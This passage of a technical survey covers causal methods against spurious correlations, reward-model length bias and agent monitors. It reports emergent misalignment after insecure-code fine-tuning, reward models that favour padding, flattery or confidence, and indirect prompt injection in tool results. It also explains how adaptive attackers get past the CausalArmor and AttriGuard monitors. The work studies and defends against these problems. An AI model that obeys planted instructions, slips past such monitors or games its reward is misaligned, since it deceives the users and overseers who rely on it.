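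*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three text data sets, using misleading features of three origins. Each feature predicted the label more strongly in one training environment than in the other, and its correlation with the label was reversed in the final test. The classifier was a single trained layer on top of a fixed language model. The table gives the difference from ordinary training in percentage points, as a range over the data sets.

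| Origin of the misleading feature | Accuracy lost if the correlation holds | Accuracy gained if it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| The label generates it | 2.2–5.6 | 38.1–58.1 |
| Confounding | 2.2–11.7 | 6.9–45.5 |
| Selection | 4.5–7.8 | 8.0–49.2 |

The method helps on average if the probability of a complete reversal exceeds c / (c + g), the threshold from the previous section, which ranges from 4% to 36% depending on the setting. A partial change would have to be more likely than that for the method to help.

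The method worked for all three origins, so a developer does not need to know which one applies, but it makes other assumptions. The misleading correlation must differ between the training environments, or the method cannot detect it. The genuine relationship must be the same in every environment. If a joke about suicide hurts people in a support group but not on a film forum, the method may treat a real sign of harm as spurious. If the label causes the text, the share of each label must also be stable across environments.

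Grunenwald and colleagues also tried more natural features. In biographies, gender predicts profession, and when the researchers reversed this link at test time, the method raised average accuracy from 43% to 79% across ten pairs of professions. It did less well with actors' names, which already carry associations from the language model's earlier training. The researchers inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. A strong penalty reduced the damage done by misleading names from 18.6 to 4.9 points, but it also lowered overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. In both cases, the researchers built the environments to expose the problem. They cite earlier benchmarks with naturally occurring environments, where there was little or no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

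*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid choosing a graph in advance. The method considers three candidate graphs, each with its own independence condition, and measures how badly a useful representation violates each condition. It then gives the most weight to the condition that the representation can satisfy while still predicting the label. The method instead assumes that one of the three graphs is right and that the environments vary enough to tell them apart.

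### Do causal features transfer better?

The argument for ignoring non-causal features is based on the idea that causes keep their relationship to an outcome when other things change. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had separate domains for training and testing, such as people of different races.

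The researchers used published work to sort the features of each task. In the diabetes task, they classed education and former smoking as causal, and obesity and exercise as "arguably causal" because diabetes may also affect them. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, meaning diabetes causes them. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features.

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features, which included the causal ones, came next. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Using only causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either. The drop was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks, and causal features had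 an advantage in only one, where the model simply predicted the most common label. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had anti-causal features. Invariant risk minimization and similar methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

The result is partly due to how little information the causal models had. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as causal. But models trained on the much larger arguably causal sets, which had 1,445 features for the same task, did not perform best either. The findings also held when the researchers moved single features in or out of the sets, except in one task about students' answers. In that task, removing the skill that a question tested improved transfer, although the skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers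 correctly.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the features Nastl and Hardt classed as causal may not have been causal in the required sense. In three tasks where these features did especially badly, many of them, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relationship to the outcome. A true causal mechanism should be stable, so either the features were misclassified or unmeasured confounders affected the relationship. Many features classed as non-causal were stable, so models that used them did better.

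This reply defends the theory more than its use in practice. Nastl and Hardt had already said that they were questioning how realistic the theory's assumptions are, and that confounding might affect the features they treated as causal. A developer who sorts features by expert judgement will face the same difficulty, and text features are harder to sort than table columns.

### The worst-case argument

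The case for using causal features is stronger when the aim is to limit the damage from a severe shift. A causal model that includes all direct causes of the outcome has the smallest possible worst-case error if the new domain differs only through interventions on the features. When the shift is mild, other models can do much better.

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated outcome,

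y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is 1 in training but may change afterwards. Suppose that x and r are independent, and that the noise and b·r each have variance 1. With unlimited training data, the average squared errors are then 1 + (1 − s)² for a model that uses all features and 1 + s² for one that uses only x.

| Value of s in use | Error with all features | Error with the causal feature only |
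|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversal) | 5 | 2 |

The causal model is better only if the other features lose more than half their original link to the outcome. Its worst error over this range is 2, compared with 5 for the other model. The tabular tasks seem to have involved mild shifts. A safety classifier may face severe ones, because people trying to evade it can choose their words to make a misleading correlation fail.

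Labelled examples from the new setting reduce the need to plan for the worst case. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give the example of predicting skin cancer in a new population, where a model could use only causes or also use a symptom whose link to the cancer may have changed. They prove for linear regression that a small sample from the new population can identify the better model if the two models' errors differ enough. Halving the difference roughly doubles the number of examples needed. When the difference is too small for the sample to detect, no method can reliably exploit the causal knowledge. Large shifts tend to create large differences, which is another reason causal knowledge is most useful when shifts are large.

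### Training on edited pairs

Instead of adding a penalty, a developer can ask people to edit each training text just enough to change its label, which gives pairs like the earlier questions about making a bomb and making bread. This removes spurious features without anyone having to list them. But each pair implies that the unedited words do not matter, which may be false.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, list mixed results from earlier work. Edited data did not improve performance on new kinds of text when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In question answering, it helped only if an edited example was much cheaper to produce than a new one, and another group found that the costs were similar.

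Joshi and He attribute this to incomplete edits. In one of their examples, an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" so that a sentence contradicts a description of children eating pizza. Changing "two children" to "three children" would have worked as well, but a classifier trained on the first edit learns to rely only on the verb. They analyse a linear model in which the genuine features have a total squared strength of 1, as do the spurious ones. In this model, training on edited data gives a larger error than training on the original data if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the genuine features' total squared strength.

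They then trained a language model on 1,400 sentence pairs, using one type of edit at a time. The model trained on edits that only inserted words classified 79% of new insertions correctly, compared with 75% for a model trained on ordinary data. On edits that changed a negation, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 69% for the ordinary model. Training on phrase replacements, a broader type of edit, transferred better. In a second data set, of yes-or-no questions, training on single-word replacements improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested.

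Editing can even strengthen a spurious correlation. Joshi and He found that the crowdsourced edits made negation a more misleading sign of contradiction than it was in the original data. A moderation data set could develop the same flaw if editors usually made hateful posts harmless by inserting "not". Using many kinds of edits reduces the risk, and in Joshi and He's experiments, accuracy on new text rose with the number of kinds.

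### Removing spurious correlations during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow data set can teach it more than the developer intended. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this with a confounder, the intention behind the data set:

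task ← curator's intention → persona

The insecure-code data was created by requesting hidden vulnerabilities, as if a malicious programmer had written them, so every example combined the task with a malicious persona. When the same kind of code was given an educational purpose, the broader misbehaviour did not appear.

Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model as usual. In each weight matrix it finds the single pattern, u·vᵀ, that accounts for most of the change, and assumes that this pattern represents the persona. It then starts again from the original model and removes that pattern from every training gradient g:

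g − ⟨g, u·vᵀ⟩ u·vᵀ

GRASP leaves the original model's representation of the persona in place but prevents fine-tuning from strengthening it. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 59.1% of a model's answers to general questions were misaligned, or 4.0% excluding incoherent answers. With GRASP, both figures were zero, and the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of tests, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier method, which removes concepts that people have labelled, left 0.5% of coherent answers misaligned and reduced the rate of vulnerable code to 84.8%.

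GRASP assumes that the persona pushes the weights in one consistent direction, that the task spreads its influence over many directions, and that the persona's push is much stronger than the task's. With plenty of data, the overlap between the pattern found and the true persona is at least

1 − 2 × (strength of task / strength of persona) / √(number of task directions)

With 16 task directions, this guarantees an overlap of 0.9 if the persona is five times as strong as the task and 0.5 if they are equally strong. There is no guarantee if the task is twice as strong as the persona, and the method might then remove part of the task instead. The researchers chose data sets that plausibly met the assumptions, and they recommend inspecting the pattern before removing it. Results were weaker on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, where the estimated probability of a right-leaning answer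 to political questions was 0.34 before fine-tuning, 0.47 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 with GRASP. For classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose spurious features as explicit rules, and checks that the classifier relies on them before removing their influence.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, assume a different graph for reasoning problems:

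events → question ← logical structure → answer

In the assumed causal graph, the events in a question, such as smoking or setting an alarm, have no arrow to the answer, so Gui and Ji replace them with random letters in both training and use. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 logic problems. On test problems whose events contradicted common sense, accuracy was 61.5% with the original wording and 83.8% with letters. On ordinary problems, the letters reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 89.0%. With the full training set, this loss nearly disappeared, and accuracy on the problems that contradicted common sense was 91.5% with letters, compared with 58.0% with the original wording.

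In formal logic, a causal diagram can correctly omit the arrow from an argument's subject to its validity, because validity by definition does not depend on subject. A diagram for a safety classifier usually needs an arrow from a request's subject to its harmfulness. If a developer replaced the events in "How to kill a Python process" and "How to kill a neighbour" with letters, the two questions could become identical, and a classifier could not block one without blocking the other.

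## Reward models that separate assumed causes of quality from style

An answer's length, tone and formatting sometimes affect its quality, so a reward model cannot simply ignore them, just as a safety classifier cannot simply ignore a request's subject. Several methods use a causal graph to separate the attributes that make an answer good from those that merely accompany good answers. These methods raise benchmark scores, but the scores cannot show whether a method has removed a bias or part of what makes an answer good.

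### How length gets into the reward

To fit the Bradley–Terry model to people's choices, training reduces this loss for each pair of answers, where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) as before:

−log σ(r of chosen answer − r of rejected answer)

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each pair changes a feature's weight in proportion to

(1 − P) × (feature in chosen answer − feature in rejected answer)

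where P is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Length therefore gains weight when people choose longer answers more often than the model predicts, whatever their reasons.

This extra weight would disappear if the other features captured quality perfectly, but they rarely do. Suppose that quality and length both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that the model sees quality only through a proxy with added noise of variance 1. The best linear estimate of quality is then

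0.43 × proxy + 0.29 × length

even though length has no effect on quality. The estimate is sound as a prediction, but a language model trained to maximise it can raise its reward just by writing more. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, in which a hidden variable, user engagement, drives both the quality of the content and its length. In real data, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) compared the scores and lengths of 4,000 answers and found that an ordinary reward model tended to score longer ones much higher.

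### The graph that these methods share

Causal reward models generally assume a graph like this:

question and answer → causal attributes → true reward
question and answer → spurious attributes

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives factuality and relevance as examples of causal attributes, and length and formatting as examples of spurious ones. The strong assumption is that spurious attributes have no direct effect on the true reward. This implies that two answers to the same question deserve the same reward if their causal attributes are equal, however much they differ in style. Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the relationship between causal attributes and reward would stay the same if other people judged the answers or another model wrote them.

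*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of spurious attributes on the learned reward from methods that strengthen the influence of causal ones. It puts Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues, in the second group. CausalRM, from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, mainly weakens the influence of spurious attributes.

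### Crome: teaching the difference with edited answers

Crome changes the training data and leaves the reward model's architecture alone. It has five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with its chosen and rejected answers and names five causal attributes.
2. For each attribute, it rewrites the chosen answer to be worse in that respect and the rejected answer to be better. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better version counts as preferred.
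3. To make neutral pairs, the developer attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Two answers about global warming are equally useless to someone who asked how to bake bread, so their differences in length or layout should not matter.
4. The developer keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is unsure or wrong.
5. The reward model trains on the original and new pairs together. For ties, the loss is −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the two rewards. This is smallest when d is zero.

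The researchers expanded about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, to about 3.5 times as many. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs with answers taken from other questions but does not name any attributes. The table shows how often each reward model that compares two answers directly picked the better one.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
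|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, a general benchmark | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Safety questions in RewardBench | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| reWordBench, which rephrases or clutters the texts | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

Crome gained nothing on data like its training data and gained the most on altered texts, as expected of a method that reduces reliance on style. With Bradley–Terry reward models, it beat RRM by only 2.0 points on RewardBench and did 3.3 points worse on difficult chat questions.

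Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to select the best of several answers to harmful requests. With two candidates, the selected answer was harmful in 32% to 33% of cases for all three reward models. With 32 candidates, the rate rose least for Crome, to 39.4%, compared with 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for ordinary training.

Every variant that included some kind of neutral pair did better than training on the upgraded and degraded answers alone, probably because an edit seldom changes only one attribute. When the language model makes an answer clearer, for instance, it may also make it longer, so the edited pairs can teach the reward model to prefer longer answers. Crome's theoretical guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that causal attributes never affect spurious ones.

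### CausalRM: splitting the representation

CausalRM needs no list of attributes. A language model turns the question and answer into a vector h. An encoder then maps h to two shorter vectors, c and s. The 128 numbers in c should hold the causal factors, and the 512 in s should hold the spurious ones. The reward is a linear function of c alone.

Several training terms are meant to sort the information correctly. Leaving out their weights, the encoder minimises

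preference loss + information in c + information in s + reconstruction error − adversary's loss

The preference loss is the Bradley–Terry loss for rewards computed from c. The two information terms penalize unnecessary information in c and s. The reconstruction error measures how badly c and s together reproduce h. The adversary is a second linear function that learns to predict people's preferences from s. Its loss is subtracted, so the encoder learns to make s useless for predicting them.

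*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports the following accuracies on pairs of answers. The two earlier methods are GoalRM, which learns representations of goals, and InfoRM, which limits the information in a single vector.

| Test pairs | Standard reward model | Better of two earlier methods | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same source as the training data | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
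| Mathematics, other benchmarks | 83.0% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, same source as the training data | 70.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, other benchmarks | 59.7% | 60.7% | 62.3% |

The researchers then used each reward model to train a language model to solve mathematics problems. On problems from the same sources, the language model answered 74.0% correctly when trained with CausalRM, 72.5% with GoalRM and 67.8% with the standard reward model.

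The CausalRM experiments also tested the effect of a spurious feature. In the training data, 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones began with "Sure, here is the response:". In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. The standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on clean data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. Another test changed only the final answer in a solution. When a right answer was replaced with a wrong one, CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model.

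These results are good, but the causal graph may not explain them. The adversary removes from s whatever predicts preferences. If people often choose longer answers, length predicts preferences, so the adversary pushes length out of s while the preference loss favours keeping it in c. Only the limit on the information in c counteracts this. Removing both information limits lowered accuracy on the other mathematics benchmarks by 11.0 points, compared with 4.1 for removing the adversary and 3.1 for removing the split. Much of the robustness may therefore come from compression, which needs no causal graph, although removing the limits may also have made training unstable.

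The paper proves that CausalRM's approach can recover the causal factors, but only under conditions that ordinary preference data may not meet. The spurious factors must vary enough between environments, such as different groups of annotators, and the distribution of c must be the same in all of them. The training loss does not compare environments, so it does not enforce the second condition.

### Who decides what counts as quality

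In Crome, a language model selects the attributes that count as causes of quality, and its selection may differ for each question. In the paper's worked example, the user asks for a table with two causes of global warming, and the language model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as causal. The same paper uses formatting and length as its standard examples of spurious attributes. Both views are defensible because this user asked for a table, but they imply that the arrow from format to quality exists for some questions and not for others.

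The list in this example can also go wrong, because it counts leaving out essential details as a way to increase conciseness. If the language model upgraded an answer this way, the reward model would learn to prefer a worse answer, even though no person had expressed that preference. The attributes also overlap. To make the good answer less clear, the language model deleted the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat, which also made the answer less complete.

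If the list omits a real cause of quality, the reward model gets no edited pairs for it and has to learn it from the original preferences. The neutral pairs may then do some harm. For example, an insulting answer is worse than a polite one even when both are irrelevant, but Crome labels them a tie.

In CausalRM, the preference labels and the limits on information determine what counts as a cause of quality. The method doesn't rely on a list of causes that could be wrong, but it can keep any bias that most annotators share. It might also drop a real cause of quality that seldom affects the labels, such as a warning about a rare but dangerous drug interaction.

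Other methods rely on the developer to name the spurious features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* corrects five types of bias chosen in advance, and uses validation data to decide how many of the model's neurons to alter for each. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead trains reward models with a penalty, based on counterfactual invariance, for depending on a named feature. With stronger penalties, its models ranked shorter answers higher, which the paper presents as a reduction in length bias. It could equally be a new bias against long answers, and we cannot tell which from the ranking alone.

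### When a longer answer is better

A small model shows why correcting for length can remove quality. Suppose an answer's quality is the number of useful points it makes, n. Each point takes one unit of length and the answer also contains p units of padding, so its length is L = n + p. The reward model is biased towards length:

reward = n + b × L

A developer who knew b would subtract b × L. In practice, the developer might regress the reward on length and subtract the whole slope. If n and p are independent, the slope is b + s, where

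s = Var(n) / (Var(n) + Var(p))

is the share of the variation in length that comes from content. The corrected reward is therefore n − s × L. The regression has attributed to length some of the credit that belongs to content, which is a common cause of length and quality. The table uses b = 0.5.

| Answer | Useful points | Padding | Uncorrected reward | Corrected, s = 0.2 | Corrected, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
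| Full | 5 | 1 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Brief | 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Padded | 2 | 12 | 9.0 | −0.8 | −9.2 |

Without correction, the padded answer ranks first. If padding causes most of the variation in length (s = 0.2), the correction puts the full answer first. If content causes most of it (s = 0.8), as it might for requests to explain a medical procedure, the correction ranks the brief answer above the full one. A developer can measure b + s but cannot separate b from s without an independent measure of content.

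Content can also mediate the effect of length on quality, for instance if a model that has learned to write more uses the space to make additional points. Requiring the reward to stay the same at every length then blocks a real effect of length on quality, as adjusting for a mediator does.

The best length also depends on the task. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a reward that peaks at a certain level of conciseness, and that level is higher for summaries than for creative writing. A single length correction would therefore be wrong for at least one of these tasks.

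Public leaderboards make similar corrections. Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers to those of a reference model if both had the same length. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous answers, has a style-controlled ranking that adds length and formatting to its Bradley–Terry regression. These corrections stop a model from rising in the ranking by padding its answers. But if longer answers win partly because they contain more useful information, the correction can also penalise a model for being thorough.

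### Evidence of over-correction

One published method fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it, assuming that everything the curve captures is bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this method on five reward models. Across all answers to the prompts in AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But reward models are used to compare answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this new bias was larger than the original one. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and for one of them the accuracy of the answers it selected fell by 3.6 points.

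*One Bias After Another* (2026) also found signs of over-correction in reward models that their developers had trained to have no length bias.

A correction can also replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token the language model wrote. They did four training runs without the penalty and four at each of two penalty strengths.

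| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in word fragments | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | unchanged | unchanged |

Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the decline. According to the paper, this happened because a length penalty discourages the model from expressing doubt and reward models tend to favour confident answers. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

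Length is also linked to flattery. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although flattery did not increase significantly in the training experiment.

The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers, including accuracy on RewardBench, can be used to tell whether a correction has removed a bias, shifted it to another feature or removed quality. This holds even if the true reward of every answer is known, because the outcome also depends on which answers the language model produces when trained against the corrected reward, and a fixed set may not contain them. The developer must therefore train a language model, or at least select among many of its answers, and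 then measure both true quality and the features that the correction did not target. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena judge a model's own answers, but they do not report changes in these other features.

The paper found that none of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported all the necessary evidence. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of those five, this finding comes from the paper's own tests.

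### What preference data must contain

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar approach the problem from the data. They set out conditions that are sufficient for a reward model to predict preferences between answers it has never seen:

- The recorded choice is the one the person would make for that question and that pair of answers.
- No unmeasured variable affects both the texts a person sees and the person's preferences.
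- A limited set of features captures everything about the texts that affects the reward.
- Every combination of these features can occur in the data.

If these conditions hold, the model can score a new answer based on how people judged other answers with the same features. The last condition often barely holds. For example, complete answers are usually long, so the data contain few that are both complete and concise. The model then has little evidence about whether people value completeness or length.

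To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback's ratings of how truthful each answer is and how well it follows instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then trained ordinary reward models on data with different degrees of correlation between the two ratings.

| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
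|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Both features are real causes of the reward here, so a perfect list of causal attributes would not solve the problem. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers deliberately collect answers with rare combinations of features. Crome's edited answers do something similar, if the edits change what they are supposed to change.

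### Raters who write their own questions

The second condition fails when people rate answers to questions they wrote themselves. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users, and also like detailed answers full of jargon. Expertise is then a confounder of the text and the preference:

expertise → question → answer → reward
expertise → reward

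Suppose experts write 80% of the questions about drug interactions and prefer the technical answer 90% of the time, while other users prefer it 20% of the time. Across all ratings of these questions, the technical answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the time. A developer who used a reward model trained on these ratings for a public health website would train its chatbot to write technical answers, even though non-experts prefer a different answer 80% of the time.

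Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this kind of confounding with a data set in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The first group mostly asked for assistance, while the second tried to provoke harmful answers. An earlier team had added artificial labels for how each group would have judged the other's conversations. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often a rater's aim matched the type of question, from 50% (no confounding) to 100%.

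They compared three reward models, all of which used the rater's aim. The first received it as an extra input. The second had a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each aim. The third added an adversary to make the aim, and so the type of question, harder to predict from the representation. When aim and question always matched in training, all three were just under 55% accurate on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. When the training data included some mismatched cases, the second model did much better than the first, and the third did better still, especially when confounding was strong.

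The causal structure therefore helped only when the data contained some of the missing combinations. The experiment also required the developer to know each rater's aim, which ordinary preference data do not record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring their aims from other information about the raters.

### The missing test of a wrong graph

No experiment described in this section tested a reward model with a deliberately wrong graph. In the simulation with user engagement, length has no effect on preferences by construction, so a method that assumes this is bound to perform well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlations in the data, and the CausalRM researchers removed parts of their method, but neither changed the graph's assumptions about the causes of quality.

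Srivastava and colleagues came closest when they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with a weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B. Crome's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 72.7% to 67.9% on reWordBench. Crome still did better than RRM, but its lead on reWordBench shrank from 8.0 to 3.2 points. Because the weaker model both named the attributes and edited the answers, the loss could come from a worse list or from worse edits. Keeping the same model for the edits and changing only the list would separate the two.

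## Monitors that assume what drives an AI agent's actions

Researchers have tested monitors for AI agents on cases where the assumed causal structure is wrong, but nobody seems to have done this for reward models. One common assumption is that the user's request, rather than outside content, should drive an agent's actions. This fails when the user leaves a detail for the agent to look up. Another is that a model's written reasoning mediates the effect of its prompt on its answer or action. This fails when the model reaches its answer through some process other than that reasoning.

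### Removing each source in turn

Planting instructions in the web pages, emails or files that an agent reads is known as indirect prompt injection. Filters that look for suspicious wording can miss instructions phrased in a new way, so some monitors examine what caused an action. They assume this graph:

user's request → choice of action
outside content → details of the action

The arrow from outside content to the choice of action is missing, or at least weak, unless there is an attack.

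Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much a source supports an action by removing the source. Let Y be the action the agent proposes, C everything it has read, and X one part of C. Then

support of X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

The monitor makes this comparison only for privileged actions, such as sending a message or moving money. It flags a tool result if

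support of the tool result > support of the request − τ

after dividing both by the length of the action. With the default of τ = 0, it flags any tool result that supports the action more than the request does. Since many commercial models do not reveal the probabilities, a smaller model estimates them.

After a flag, a language model removes instructions from the flagged result, the monitor hides the reasoning that the agent has written since reading that result, and the agent chooses again. The flag itself does not block the action.

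Kim and colleagues tested the monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. The attack figures below are ranges across three styles of attack.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no monitor | Successful attacks, CausalArmor | Ordinary tasks completed, no monitor | Ordinary tasks completed, CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
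| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% |

CausalArmor made ordinary tasks take 22% to 30% longer. With Gemini 3 Pro, a defence that cleans every tool result was about as secure, but the agent completed only 77.3% of ordinary tasks and took 78% longer. In a harder test, the attacker was a language model that read the conversation and adapted to it. CausalArmor reduced the attacker's success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%.

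### Weakening outside content instead of removing it

Removing a tool result takes away its information as well as any instructions in it. *AttriGuard* tries to separate the two:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. A language model rewrites the outside content to keep the facts but weaken their power to direct the agent. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent.
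3. The same agent chooses its next action again, using the rewritten content and the original record of its earlier actions.
4. If the rerun contains the same call, the original call goes ahead. If it contains the same tool with different arguments, a language model judges whether the original call still serves the user's task. If the tool does not appear at all, the monitor blocks the call.

Keeping the earlier actions fixed matters because two free runs would gradually drift apart for harmless reasons, and the comparison would mix that drift with the effect of the content. Ideally, the monitor would compute

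log P(call | original content) − log P(call | rewritten content)

but it can usually observe only whether the call survives.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard stopped every attack of four fixed types against agents based on four models. With Llama 3.3 70B, the agent completed 54.4% of ordinary tasks with the monitor and 59.8% without it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed more tasks with the monitor. Runs took about three times as long. A lighter rewrite preserves more information but removes less control. When tested with a third model, it raised the completion rate from 70.6% to 76.5% but let 12.2% of attacks succeed.

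The researchers also gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with about 25% or more against the other defences they tested. In every successful attack, the attacker's goal could pass for a useful step in the user's task. The user's request then supported the action, so the survival test had little to detect.

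These results leave out 4 of the benchmark's 96 user tasks because those tasks let content that an attacker could change entirely determine the agent's action. For example, a user might ask the agent to complete the to-do list in a file. The file then determines the action with the user's permission, so the assumed graph is wrong. Many requests delegate less but still leave something for a tool to supply.

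### The same payment with a different source

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Alice. The user may include Alice's account number or leave the agent to look it up. The payment is the same either way, but CausalArmor's formula can give very different results, as these invented probabilities show.

| | User gives the number | Tool gives the number |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the payment, everything included | 0.8 | 0.8 |
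| Without the request | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Without the tool result | 0.7 | 0.0001 |
| Support of the request | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Support of the tool result | 0.1 | 9.0 |

An agent can hardly guess an account number, so whichever source supplies it gets most of the support. With τ = 0, the monitor allows the payment in the first column and flags it in the second.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 constructed cases. Six involved payments, and the rest involved sending emails or adding people to calendar events or a messaging service. In each case, the researchers moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. The value, the action, its intended effect and the user's permission stayed the same.

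For comparison, the researchers changed each action into an unauthorised one that used the same tool, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. The score is how strongly the request supports the action minus how strongly outside content does, so a lower score suggests an attack more strongly. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each computed the score.

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average change when the value moved to a tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
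| Average change when the action became unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which moving the value lowered the score | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Cases in which the unauthorised action scored lower | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases in which moving the value had the larger effect | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The harmless change moved the score towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both models. On average it moved the score about twice as far as the change that made the action unauthorised, although with Gemma this was true of only a small majority of cases. The value that changed source accounted for 99.7% of the movement with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma, as expected from the account-number example.

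The score still contains information about attacks, because unauthorised actions scored lower on average, but no threshold separated them well from authorised actions. A threshold that flagged none of the authorised actions caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. The default threshold caught 75% with Llama and 92% with Gemma, but also flagged 62.5% and 73% of the authorised actions.

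Constructed cases cannot show how often the problem arises in practice. Ahad and colleagues also examined 29 privileged decisions from 25 harmless benchmark tasks. The request had more support than outside content in 75% of decisions when the user had supplied the necessary value, and in 17% when the agent had to find it. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points, but the results show that ordinary tasks can produce the pattern.

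### Influence is not authority

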